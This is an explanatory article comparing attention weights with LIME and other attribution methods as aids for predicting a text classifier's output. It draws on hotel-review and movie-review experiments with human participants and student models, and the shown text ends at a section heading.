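# Do attention weights or post-hoc attributions better help people predict a model's output?

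## Attention weights, LIME scores and tests of prediction

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a few classes, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "genuine" or "deceptive" for a hotel review. Many text classifiers are transformers, neural networks that represent each word partly through the words around it. They are often accurate, but their output alone doesn't show which words led to it. Researchers commonly use two methods to show this. They can display the network's attention weights, numbers between 0 and 1 that the network already computes and that measure how much it uses one piece of the text when representing another. Or they can run a separate procedure after the model has made its prediction, called a post-hoc method, to give each word an attribution, a score for its part in the output. LIME is a popular post-hoc method for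 text.

Attention weights and LIME scores are both usually shown as coloured words, but they are computed differently and their numbers mean different things. This difference matters when people use them to predict what a model will do. Researchers call a person's ability to predict a model's output simulatability, and they usually measure it as the gain in correct predictions from seeing explanations.

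### How a transformer classifies a review

The human experiments that compare attention with post-hoc scores mostly used relatives of BERT, a transformer from Google that Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced in *BERT* (2018). BERT first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. "Scrolling", to take an example from *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), becomes "scroll" and "##ing". BERT also puts an artificial token at the front of every text, CLS, short for classification. In the base version of the model each token then becomes a vector, a list of 768 numbers, and twelve successive layers revise all the vectors. After the last layer the classifier keeps only the vector at the CLS position, $C$, and computes

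$$p = \text{softmax}(CW^{\top})$$

where $W$ is a small matrix with one row of learned numbers per class. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each number it receives and divides by the total, so that the results are all positive and add up to 1. They serve as class probabilities. If "positive" gets 0.66 and "negative" 0.34, the output is "positive".

The CLS token has no meaning of its own, so whatever its final vector holds about the review must have come from the other tokens. It arrives there through attention, the operation around which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues built the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). In each layer every token has three further vectors, a query, a key and a value, which the layer gets by multiplying the token's current vector by three learned matrices. To update a token, the layer compares that token's query $q$ with the key $k_t$ of every token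 $t$ in the text and mixes the values $v_t$ in proportion to the match:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_t/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_u \exp(q \cdot k_u/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{result} = \sum_t \alpha_t v_t$$

The dot product $q \cdot k_t$ grows as the two vectors match better, $d is the number of entries in each vector, and the $\alpha_t$ are the attention weights. When vectors have many entries, their dot products can grow so large that the softmax puts nearly all the weight on one token. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this would hamper training, so they divided the dot products by $\sqrt{d}$. If a text has three tokens with scaled dot products of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

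Attention weights are computed from exponentials, so they cannot be negative. Because they sum to 1, one token's weight can rise only if the total weight on the other tokens falls. The weight $\alpha_t$ sets how much of $v_t$ goes into the weighted sum. Whether $v_t$ pushes the output towards "positive" or "negative" depends on what $v_t$ contains and on the later steps of the network, neither of which is used to compute the weight.

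### From 144 tables to one score per word

The base version of BERT has twelve layers, and each layer carries out this computation in twelve parallel units called heads, each with its own learned matrices. This produces 144 tables of attention weights. For a review of 100 tokens, each table has 100 rows and 100 columns, so there are 1.44 million weights for one prediction. An experimenter who wants to highlight ten words has to summarize these weights.

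In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) showed people attention and LIME highlights. For the attention highlights, they took the CLS token's row from each of the final layer's twelve attention tables and averaged the rows. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, do the same with the models they train to imitate a classifier. The rationale is that the classifier uses only the final CLS vector, and this row controls the last step at which the words feed into that vector.

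Averaging the final layer's attention weights across heads is one choice among several. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) describes a common alternative, which takes each token's highest weight across the heads, and notes that the two can produce very different explanations. Using only the final layer also discards the weights from the other eleven. Each of those layers has already mixed information from neighbouring tokens into the vector at the position of "funny", so the final layer's weight on that position is not purely weight on the word. Some weight also goes to punctuation and the CLS token, so the scores on the visible words normally add up to less than 1.

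### How LIME scores a word

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) does not use these internals. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) designed it in *Why Should I Trust You?* for any classifier that a user can query. It deletes words from the input, records how the output changes, and fits a linear model to those changes that is simple enough to read. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes the standard version for text.

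For a review with $d$ distinct words, LIME makes 5,000 altered copies by default. For each copy, it draws a random number $s$ between 1 and $d$, picks $s$ of the words at random and deletes every occurrence of them. It then records which words remain in copy $i$, with $z_{ij} = 1$ if word $j$ is still there and 0 if not, and queries the classifier for the probability $y_i$ of one chosen class, such as "positive".

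A copy that has lost most of its words no longer resembles the review much, so LIME gives it less weight in the fit. The weight depends only on the share of words deleted:

$$\pi_i = \exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-s/d})^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

The setting $\nu$, the bandwidth, is 0.25 by default. A copy that lacks a tenth of its words then gets a weight of 0.98, one that lacks half of them 0.50, and an empty one about 0.0003. Finally LIME looks for the intercept $\beta_0$ and the coefficients $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_d$ that minimise

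$$\sum_i \pi_i \Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_j \beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2$$

plus a penalty on large coefficients, which hardly matters with 5,000 copies and a few dozen words. The coefficients are the attributions. Roughly speaking, $\beta_j$ estimates how much higher the probability of the chosen class is when word $j$ is in the text than when it is missing, across many ways of deleting the other words. The intercept is the linear model's estimate for a text with none of the words left. Implementations often keep only the handful of words that matter most.

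For simple classifiers, Mardaoui and Garreau confirmed the result mathematically. If the classifier is linear, LIME's coefficient for a word is close to the word's true contribution. This guarantee does not extend to transformers. LIME's linear model adds words up one at a time and cannot express that "not" reverses "good". Ribeiro and colleagues accept that a faithful explanation of this form may not exist where the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the review. LIME's scores also depend on its bandwidth, which Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose. In one of their examples, the coefficient of the word "came" is negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. So the sign of a LIME score, its main advantage over attention, can depend on a setting that few users change. LIME also needs thousands of queries for each review, whereas attention weights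 are computed as part of the prediction.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, one of two other post-hoc methods that often appear in the comparisons. SHAP reveals an input's features one at a time, records how the model's expected output changes at each step, and averages each feature's changes over all possible orders. These signed scores and a base value, the expected output when no features are known, add up to the model's output, a property that LIME does not guarantee.

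*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, which scores each feature by accumulating the output's sensitivity to it along a straight line from a neutral baseline (for text, vectors of zeros) to the actual input. The signed scores add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline.

### Sign and scale on one short review

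The review "Dull plot, superb acting." shows how the two kinds of score differ. The numbers in the table are invented, but they have the same form as real scores.

| Part of the text | Attention weight | LIME score for "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Dull | 0.30 | −0.31 |
| plot | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| superb | 0.34 | +0.44 |
| acting | 0.10 | +0.05 |
| CLS token, punctuation and other markers | 0.18 | |
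| Intercept | | 0.50 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 0.66 |

The sign of a LIME score shows whether a word pushed towards the chosen class or away from it. In a linear model, the sign of a coefficient gives the direction of a feature's influence and the magnitude gives the degree (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*). Attention weights have no equivalent of the sign. "Dull" and "superb" get nearly the same weight, and the column of attention weights would be the same if the question were why the model gave "negative" a probability of 0.34. LIME explains each class separately, and with two classes the scores for "negative" are those for "positive" with the signs reversed.

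Scale means the size of a score and its unit. The 0.44 for "superb" is in units of predicted probability, so it represents 44 percentage points. The 0.34 in the attention column is a share of the CLS token's attention to the text in one layer. No rule converts that share into a change in probability, even when readers can supply the missing sign from their knowledge of English, as they easily can for "superb".

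A real case looks similar. Lopardo and colleagues ran several methods on one review in a sentiment classifier, and all of them marked "questionable" as highly important. LIME was one of only two that marked it as counting against a positive verdict. The attention scores, whether averages or maxima, ranked "popular" above every other word, in disagreement with all the other methods. (In larger samples, too, attention and LIME mostly pick out different words.)

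### Two ways to test prediction

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed the two tests that most later experiments adapt. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, "regardless of the true output". In counterfactual simulation, the person originally also saw the output and had to find a change to the input that would produce a different one. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, made this open-ended task easier to score by having the experimenter change the input. The participant sees the model's output on the original text and predicts its output on the changed text. Counterfactual simulation now usually means this version. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same scheme for language models. The predictor sees the original question,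 the model's answer and an altered question, first without an explanation of that answer and then with one.

LIME's scores in the table are signed and in probability units, so a reader can use them to estimate the effect of deleting a word. If only "superb" is deleted, LIME's linear model predicts 0.66 − 0.44 = 0.22, so the output should flip to "negative". If only "Dull" is deleted, it predicts 0.97, so the class should not change. A reader can tell from the attention column that both words matter, but not whether deleting either one would change the class.

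In actual tests, experimenters tend to replace words, but LIME scores only the words in the original text. Hase and Bansal report one item where the explanation seemed to work. The model had classified "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and the altered version read "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". LIME gave "funny" and "moment" positive weights, which added up to 1.04 with the intercept, and gave "sucks" a weight of −0.23. Because the positive words survived the edit and "bothers" is much like "sucks", a reader could correctly infer that the output would stay positive. Participants with LIME or one other method got three of six answers right before they saw explanations and five of six afterwards, which is at most suggestive. On another item, the original review was "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", and LIME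 returned an intercept of 0.91 and five word scores all smaller than 0.04. These scores suggest that no word mattered much, but changing three of the five words flipped the output.

Different explanations also work best for forward and counterfactual simulation, which is a reason to keep the two sets of results separate. In the experiments in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), robust explanations, which change little between similar inputs, were best for counterfactual simulation. For forward simulation, faithful explanations and sparse ones (with few non-zero scores) did equally well, except under time pressure, when the sparse ones did better.

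### When the explanation gives away the answer

Forward simulation in its original form is open to label leakage, which means that the explanation can reveal the output to be predicted without teaching anything about the model. Suppose a participant must predict the model's output on "Dull plot, superb acting." with LIME's column in view. The column adds up to 0.66, which is above one half, so the answer is "positive". Even without the intercept, the participant can get the answer by seeing that the positive scores outweigh the negative ones. They could do this for a review in a language they cannot read, and would learn nothing that helps with the next review. Hase and Bansal point out that LIME's usual display even includes a predicted probability, which makes the task trivial.

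Attention weights leak the model's output less directly than signed scores do, but unsigned highlights can still leak it. Pruthi and colleagues give the example of a method that highlights the first token whenever the output is 0 and the second whenever it is 1. A reader who notices the pattern can predict every output without understanding why the model produced it. Even when highlights aren't designed to encode the output, readers can use their own knowledge of the words to guess it. If "superb" is highlighted and "dull" is not, the output was probably "positive". Showing explanations at test time therefore tends to favour signed scores over attention weights, regardless of what people learn about the model from either.

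The cleanest way to prevent leakage is to show explanations only during training. In Hase and Bansal's forward test, participants study 16 reviews with the model's outputs, then predict its outputs on 16 or 32 new ones. They then study the same 16 reviews with explanations added and predict the new ones again. They see no explanations while predicting, so any improvement has to come from something they carried over from studying. Pruthi and colleagues apply the same principle to machine students, which are models trained to predict another model's outputs in place of human readers. They train one student with explanations and one without, then compare how often each student's predictions match the original model's outputs on new texts without explanations. A machine student can train on thousands of examples, whereas people can study a few dozen at best. With people, the training-only design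 tests memory as well as understanding, and some of Hase and Bansal's participants said they found it hard to retain what they had learned until the prediction round.

Counterfactual simulation also avoids this problem. Participants can see the explanation while they predict the output for an edited text, but it explains the output for the original text, which they already know. Hase and Bansal also chose edits that left the output unchanged in half the cases, so repeating the known output is right only 50% of the time.

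Experimenters who want to show explanations at test time can adjust for leakage statistically. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) train a model to act as the observer and have it predict each output from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. They count an item as leaking if the explanation alone is enough to predict the output. They then measure how much the explanation adds to the input within the leaking and non-leaking groups, and average the two results. For example, if 90 of 100 items leak, and explanations raise accuracy by 20 points on those 90 but lower it by 10 on the rest, the raw gain is 17 points and the adjusted gain is 5. Hase and colleagues reasonably do not treat leakage as a defect in itself, since a good reason for an answer usually points to the answer. They estimate that human-written explanations leaked the answer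 about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another.

### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Studies of explanations have measured whether participants find the true label, whether they predict the model's output, how quickly they answer, and how highly they rate the explanation, often calling all four "usefulness". These measures can give different results. Suppose the author of the review "Dull plot, superb acting." disliked the film, but the model labels the review "positive". A participant who answers "negative" has found the true label but failed to predict the model's output. The highlights might still have helped that participant answer faster, and the participant might still call the explanation excellent.

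In a study by Lai and colleagues, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive and were scored on the share they judged correctly. *Evaluating self-attention interpretability through human-grounded experimental protocol* (Bhan, 2023) measured reaction times and correct response rates, and found an attention-based score comparable to the usual methods on both. Quality ratings are easier to collect than these measures but are a poor substitute for them. Hase and Bansal had participants rate explanations from 1 to 7 on whether they showed why the system "thought what it did". On text, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in the rater's accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, so there may be no relation between the two.

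The hardest tasks to tell apart are predicting the model's output and finding the true answer, because a good model is usually right. The review classifier in Hase and Bansal's experiment was correct on about 81% of its test reviews, so someone who judged every review correctly but knew nothing about the model would match its output 81% of the time, with or without explanations. For Lai and colleagues' BERT classifier, the figure would be about 91%. The two tasks have different answers only where the model is wrong, so a test of prediction needs enough of the model's errors. Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, so that guessing the true label would match the model's output only 50% of the time. The accuracies measured this way do not apply to everyday use, where errors are rarer, but differences between explanation methods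 become much easier to attribute to the methods.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects what determined the output, from plausibility, how convincing people find it. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Correct prediction is better evidence of faithfulness than a high rating, which is closer to evidence of plausibility. But the link between prediction and faithfulness is loose in both directions. A highlight that leaks the output can produce perfect predictions while being wholly unfaithful, and a full list of a network's parameters is perfectly faithful but would be no use to a person. Much of the argument over attention since 2019, which Bibal, Cardon and colleagues survey in *Is Attention Explanation?* (2022), is about faithfulness, and settling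 it would not establish whether seeing the weights helps people predict the model's output.

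## Judging hotel reviews with attention or LIME highlights

Lai and colleagues showed people either attention or LIME highlights from the same BERT classifier. Participants who saw LIME highlights were 5 to 7 percentage points more accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews than those who saw attention highlights. This may not mean that LIME explains BERT better, because only the LIME highlights had a sign, and spotting fake reviews is a different task from predicting BERT's output.

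### The reviews, the classifiers and the highlights

The 1,600 reviews cover 20 hotels in Chicago. Half are genuine reviews from TripAdvisor, and half are deceptive. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, wrote the deceptive ones about imagined stays. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) reports that participants without any help told genuine from deceptive reviews correctly 51.1% of the time, about what guessing would achieve.

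Lai and colleagues trained two classifiers, a linear support vector machine (SVM) and BERT, on 80% of the reviews and kept the other 320 for testing. The SVM learns one coefficient for each word in its vocabulary and classifies a review by adding up the coefficients of its words. The SVM classified 86.3% of the test reviews correctly, and BERT 90.9%.

Every explanation highlighted ten words, with darker shades for more important ones. For the SVM, these were the words with the largest coefficients, ignoring the sign. The sign set the colour, green for words that pointed to a genuine review and red for words that pointed to a deceptive one. The LIME highlights for BERT used the same colours, based on LIME's coefficients. The attention highlights marked the words with the highest averaged final-layer weights in shades of blue, since attention weights have no sign. Both BERT methods came from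 *Many Faces of Feature Importance* (Lai, Cai and Tan, 2019), which added up the attention on the pieces of each word and fitted LIME to 1,000 altered copies of a review, a fifth of the usual number.

The study consisted of three experiments, each with 480 participants from the United States, 80 in each of six conditions. Every participant judged 20 test reviews as genuine or deceptive, so each condition produced 1,600 judgements, five for every test review. Participants earned $2.50 plus five cents for each review they labelled correctly. *Empowering Humans in Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, 2022), a doctoral thesis that includes the study, gives the exact accuracies.

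### Tutorials without highlights

In the first experiment, Lai and colleagues tested whether people could learn the SVM's patterns from a short tutorial and then apply them unaided. One tutorial listed guidelines from earlier research, for example that deceptive reviews contain more superlatives and genuine ones include more detail about the room's layout. Three others consisted of ten training reviews. Participants guessed whether each review was genuine, then saw the true answer, the SVM's prediction and the red and green highlights.

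The experimenters chose the reviews for one of these three tutorials at random. For another they used SP-LIME, an algorithm that covers as many important words as possible, and for the third they used a new algorithm based on spaced repetition, which makes important words come up again after a gap. A fifth tutorial combined the guidelines with the spaced-repetition examples, and a control group had no tutorial.

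The control group got 54.6% right. Accuracy was 60.9% after random examples, 60.4% after the guidelines, 59.2% after the combined tutorial, 57.9% after spaced repetition and 57.8% after SP-LIME. An analysis of variance, which tests whether several averages differ by more than chance, gave p = 0.008, but the choice of tutorial accounted for only about 3% of the variation between participants. In pairwise tests corrected for multiple comparisons, only random examples (p = 0.007) and guidelines (p = 0.018) were significantly better than the control. No tutorial was significantly better than another.

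Participants' opinions of the tutorials did not match their accuracy. The group that studied random examples was the most accurate, yet it had the lowest share of participants who called their tutorial useful, at 61.3%, compared with 90.0% for the combined tutorial.

Lai and colleagues interviewed 16 engineering students before the experiments, and the interviews suggest why the tutorials taught so little. All 12 students who had studied examples were confused about why certain words were highlighted, and seven of them resorted to memorizing words or matching patterns. For example, "Chicago" points to a deceptive review because people who imagine a stay tend to name the city, while real guests mention specific places. Highlighting the word in red doesn't explain this.

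### What the sign added

In the second experiment, everyone took the combined tutorial and then judged reviews with different amounts of on-screen help, all of it from the SVM.

| Help while judging | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 60.4 |
| Ten words in blue | 57.8 |
| Ten words in red and green | 70.7 |
| Red and green words, SVM's prediction | 72.3 |
| The same, plus guidelines | 70.5 |
| The same, plus guidelines and a statement that the SVM is about 86% accurate | 74.0 |

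The blue highlights and the red and green ones marked the same ten words in each review, but only the red and green ones showed which way each word pushed the SVM's prediction. Showing the direction raised participants' accuracy by 12.9 percentage points (p < 0.001). Participants who saw blue highlights did not do measurably better than those with no help (p = 0.67), even though they had just studied red and green examples in the tutorial.

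The sign probably helps partly because it leaks the label. The balance of red and green hints at the SVM's output, and people who are close to chance on their own do better by copying a classifier that is right 86% of the time. Adding the SVM's actual prediction to the red and green words raised accuracy by only 1.6 points, which was not significant, presumably because the colours already conveyed much of the information in the prediction. In their earlier experiment, Lai and Tan left the sign out "to avoid revealing predicted labels".

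However, participants did not simply copy the SVM, which would have given them an accuracy of around 86%. Only 26 of the 320 who saw red and green words did better than the SVM on the 20 reviews they each judged.

### SVM coefficients, BERT attention and BERT LIME

The third experiment compares attention with LIME. Lai and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses, including that LIME would do better because signed highlights reveal more about the decision. Participants saw one of the three kinds of highlight while they judged the reviews. Half first took a spaced-repetition tutorial that used the same kind of highlight, and the rest had no tutorial.

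| Highlights | Colours | Accuracy without tutorial (%) | Accuracy with tutorial (%) | Called the tutorial useful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM coefficients | Red and green | 64.1 | 72.8 | 85.0 |
| BERT, LIME | Red and green | 59.2 | 64.9 | 57.5 |
| BERT, attention | Blue | 54.1 | 58.2 | 47.5 |

Accuracy was higher with LIME highlights than with attention highlights, by 5.1 points without a tutorial and 6.7 points with one. The kind of highlight accounted for 13% of the variation in accuracy (p = 5 × 10⁻¹⁶) and the tutorial for 5% (p = 1.5 × 10⁻⁷). All pairwise differences between kinds of highlight were significant at p < 0.001.

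All six groups saw highlights, so the first experiment has to serve as a rough baseline. Participants there judged without highlights and got 54.6% right with no tutorial and 57.9% after the spaced-repetition tutorial for the SVM. The figures for attention highlights are almost the same, 54.1% and 58.2%, so these highlights apparently did not help. LIME's figures are 4.6 and 7.0 points above the baseline. The groups being compared were recruited separately, so this comparison is weak evidence on its own.

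The two methods differ less clearly on the other outcomes. More participants called the LIME tutorial useful than the attention tutorial, but the gap of ten percentage points is eight people out of 80, well within chance. Participants with attention highlights were slightly faster on average, taking 7.6 minutes over their 20 reviews without a tutorial and 5.3 with one, compared with 8.8 and 6.2 minutes for LIME.

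The largest gap in the table is between the two classifiers. BERT is more accurate than the SVM, so people would have done better copying BERT, but the SVM's highlights helped them more than BERT's did. The SVM's highlights led even BERT's LIME highlights, which also have a sign, by 4.9 points without a tutorial and 7.9 with one.

A likely reason is that the SVM's coefficients are consistent. "Chicago" has the same coefficient in every review, so a participant who learns that the word is red can rely on it. LIME computes a new score for the word in each review, so its size and sign can change. Lai, Cai and Tan had found that the words that matter most to BERT vary more across reviews than those that matter to an SVM, and Lai and colleagues based their hypothesis about simple models on that finding. SVM coefficients are also exactly the numbers that the SVM adds up, whereas LIME's scores approximate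 BERT. This is a reason to prefer the simpler model for help with fake reviews, but the SVM's coefficients can't help someone understand BERT because they explain a different classifier.

### Whether the method or the sign made the difference

Lai and colleagues' attention and LIME conditions differed in method, colours and highlighted words. The tutorial examples could also differ, because the spaced-repetition algorithm chooses reviews according to which words the method scores highly.

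Attention and LIME probably highlighted very different words. Lai, Cai and Tan had compared built-in measures of word importance, such as attention weights and SVM coefficients, with LIME and SHAP on three datasets, including the hotel reviews. They measured agreement between two top-ten lists by dividing the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both lists. Two lists with five words in common score 5/15, or 0.33.

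In one restaurant review, the SVM's coefficients and LIME shared five of their ten top words. For BERT, attention and LIME shared only "enough", a score of 1/19, or 0.05, and the first item on the attention list was a full stop. On the hotel reviews, the methods for BERT agreed about as much as random lists would. Lai, Cai and Tan also found that agreement tends to fall as texts get longer, and the hotel reviews average 164 tokens, against 20 for the film-review sentences in their comparison. A participant with attention highlights and a participant with LIME highlights would therefore have seen mostly different words marked in the same review.

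The third experiment alone cannot show whether LIME picked better words or only showed which way each word pushed the prediction. A group that saw LIME's ten words all in blue would have separated these two effects, but the study had no such group.

In the second experiment, the sign alone raised accuracy by 12.9 points, about twice LIME's lead over attention and so enough to explain all of it. The SVM's highlights, which worked best in red and green, did no better than attention highlights when shown in blue without the sign (57.8% against 58.2%, both after a tutorial). The sign therefore probably explains most of LIME's advantage, with the choice of words contributing little. But the second experiment used a different classifier and a slightly different tutorial, so LIME's words may have been somewhat better too.

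LIME highlights have a sign and attention highlights don't, but this difference matters less to a designer choosing a display, because it is fair to compare the two as people normally see them. The result supports showing signed LIME highlights rather than plain attention highlights in a task like this one, but not the stronger claim that LIME more accurately identifies the words BERT used.

### Spotting fakes and predicting BERT

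The participants' task was to find the true answer, and the study did not test whether they could predict BERT's output. The two differ only where BERT is wrong, which it was on 29 of the 320 test reviews, or 9.1%. If $h$ is the share of reviews that participants judge correctly and $r$ is the share of BERT's errors that they repeat, the share on which they agree with BERT is

$$m = h + 0.091\,(2r - 1)$$

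Accuracy and agreement can therefore differ by at most 9.1 points. After a tutorial, participants with LIME highlights were 64.9% accurate, so they agreed with BERT on between 55.8% and 74.0% of the reviews. For attention highlights, the range is 49.1% to 67.3%.

These ranges overlap, but participants with LIME highlights probably still agreed with BERT more often than those with attention highlights. The reverse would require participants with attention highlights to have repeated BERT's errors at least 37 percentage points more often than those with LIME highlights (28 points without a tutorial). That would be surprising, since LIME's colours generally indicate BERT's output whether it is right or wrong. LIME's lead in agreement with BERT was probably larger than its lead in accuracy.

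The second experiment reports how often participants actually agreed with the model, but the model was the SVM and its prediction was on the screen. Participants who saw the prediction and red and green words, but no guidelines, were 72.3% accurate and agreed with the SVM 74.9% of the time. They agreed with 77.5% of its correct predictions and 61.1% of its wrong ones.

Even so, agreeing with a model is different from being able to predict it. A participant who suspected that BERT had misjudged a review had a financial reason to disagree with it, but in a test of prediction they would have reason to give BERT's answer anyway. The highlights were also on the screen during the judgements, so label leakage would have favoured red and green over blue even if the experimenters had asked for BERT's output. Their first experiment removed the highlights after the tutorial, but it used only the SVM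 and asked for the true answer.

Highlights can also raise accuracy on the true answer for reasons unrelated to which words are highlighted. In Lai and Tan's earlier experiment, participants who saw only the SVM's prediction got 61.9% right, and those who also saw its ten most important words in shades of blue got 72.5%. Another version highlighted randomly chosen words. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) reanalysed the data and estimated that the real highlights raised accuracy by 10 points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13) and the random ones by 7 (3 to 10). Random words contain no information about the SVM. They seem to have helped because any highlighting made people more willing to accept the prediction, which was usually right. In the comparison of attention with LIME, participants saw no prediction, so they could be swayed this way only by one they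 had inferred from the highlights. Colours would make that inference much easier.

### Later work on the same reviews

No one seems to have directly replicated the comparison between attention and LIME by late 2026, although researchers have reused other parts of the study. *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers* (2022) also combines a tutorial with on-screen help, but uses another kind of explanation. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) adopts the LIME highlights for BERT, and *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalyses the answers from Lai and Tan's experiment. Research on fake reviews has continued to focus on the models. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) criticizes an earlier evaluation of attention weights in this field for having no feedback from end users.

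Attention and LIME both highlight words without showing why those words are predictive. In the closest follow-up, *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, Qu, Guo and Wang (2025) asked language models to suggest the wider pattern behind each predictive word, for example that deceptive reviews tend to use prominent place and brand names. In a study with 220 participants, people who read these patterns were significantly better at detecting deceptive reviews than people who saw only the words. In a smaller laboratory study, highlighted words alone confused all eight participants, and several made up reasons for them that had no basis in the classifier.

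The patterns also carry over to other cities better than the words do. Qu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words of the Chicago reviews and tested it on reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles. It was 74.0% accurate, and adding scores for the patterns raised this to 77.9%. The word "Chicago" is of little use in judging a review of a Houston hotel, but naming the hotel's city is still a sign of deception.

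Knowing why a word counts towards a label matters less when the goal is to predict a model. Someone who memorizes that "Chicago" counts towards "deceptive" can use that to predict the SVM without knowing the reason, and would be right to apply it even where it makes the SVM misclassify a review. Qu and colleagues, like Lai and colleagues, measured only whether people found the true answer. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2022) comes closer to testing prediction, because its participants predicted classifiers' outputs on new hotel reviews after seeing highlights only during their own training.

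## Learning to predict a movie-review classifier from its explanations

Pruthi and colleagues tested whether attention or LIME highlights help someone predict a model's output, which the hotel-review experiments did not test. In their experiments, published in a journal in 2022, student models learned more about a film-review classifier from attention highlights than from LIME highlights. People who studied either kind of highlight predicted the classifier's output no better than people who studied randomly highlighted words. The advantage of attention highlights for student models is consistent, but its size depends on how the models learn. The human test was too small to detect anything but a very large difference.

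### The teacher, the students and the highlights

The teacher, the classifier that the students had to imitate, was a base-size BERT. Pruthi and colleagues trained it to classify IMDb reviews as positive or negative, and it got 93.5% of its test reviews right. They then divided those test reviews into sets for training and testing the students.

Each student learned from the teacher's outputs and never saw the true labels. Most students also got training reviews with highlights on the 10% of tokens that one of seven methods ranked highest. The methods were attention, LIME, integrated gradients and four others that use the network's gradients or internal activations. At test time, every student got only the review.

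The three controls were a student with no highlights, a student with a random 10% of tokens highlighted, and a student whose highlights encoded the teacher's output. For the third student, the first 10% of tokens were highlighted if the output was "positive" and the next 10% if it was "negative". These highlights reveal the output but contain nothing that would help with a new review.

Attention and LIME again highlighted mostly different words. On average, they shared 15% of their highlighted tokens, compared with 10% for two random selections. In a 200-token review, where each method highlights 20 tokens, they would share three, compared with two by chance. Attention overlapped more with integrated gradients (24%), while LIME shared at most 16% with any other method.

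### Two ways to learn from highlights

A machine student needs some procedure for using highlights, and Pruthi and colleagues tried two. The first, attention regularization, trains the student to attend to the highlighted words. The student minimises

$$-\log p(\hat{y} \mid x) + \lambda \sum_t e_t \log \frac{e_t}{\alpha_t}$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the teacher's output on review $x$. The first term penalises the student for giving that output a low probability. The second compares the student's own attention weights $\alpha_t$ with a target $e_t$, which spreads the weight equally over the highlighted tokens and leaves almost none for the rest. If a review has 20 highlighted tokens, each has a target of about 0.05, and the penalty grows as the student's weights on them fall below that. The setting $\lambda$ determines how much the penalty counts.

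The second procedure, multitask learning, trains the student both to predict the teacher's output and to mark which tokens the explanation highlighted. Both tasks use the same internal layers, so what the student learns about finding the highlighted tokens can also help it predict the output. This works even for a student that has no attention weights.

Pruthi and colleagues first checked both procedures on film reviews in which human annotators had highlighted the passages that supported their verdict. With 600 reviews, attention regularization raised a BERT student's accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%. Multitask learning gave no benefit until the student had 900 reviews. The more of the annotators' highlights the researchers removed, the further accuracy fell (a correlation of −0.72). So the test is sensitive to the quality of the highlights, at least in this simple sense.

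### Attention ahead of LIME

The table gives the percentage of new reviews for which the student's prediction matched the teacher's output. A BiLSTM is an older kind of network that reads a text one word at a time in both directions. It can work with or without an attention layer.

| Highlights in training | BERT-base, attention regularization, 1,000 reviews | BERT-base, multitask, 4,000 | BiLSTM with attention, attention regularization, 1,000 | BiLSTM without attention, multitask, 4,000 | BiLSTM without attention, multitask, 8,000 |
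|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 93.6 | 78.2 | 71.1 | 85.1 |
| Random | 90.6 | 94.1 | 78.2 | 75.8 | 86.4 |
| Coded output | 82.8 | 93.4 | 68.0 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 94.0 | 79.5 | 77.1 | 87.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6 | 94.5 | 80.8 | 78.8 | 87.3 |
| Attention | 93.9 | 96.0 | 81.1 | 78.1 | 88.3 |

A BERT-base student that learned from 1,000 reviews with attention highlights matched the teacher's predictions 93.9% of the time, compared with 92.6% for a student that learned from 2,000 reviews without highlights. LIME highlights made almost no difference, with 91.3% agreement compared with 91.5% without highlights. Attention highlights gave the highest agreement for both BERT-base and BERT-large students, whichever procedure they used.

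The teacher was usually right, so a student that judged every review's sentiment correctly would match it about 93.5% of the time. Much of the gain from attention highlights at 1,000 reviews could therefore come from the student getting better at judging sentiment. With 2,000 reviews, the student with attention highlights matched the teacher 95.2% of the time, so it must also have reproduced at least about a quarter of the teacher's mistakes.

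### Whether the teaching favours attention

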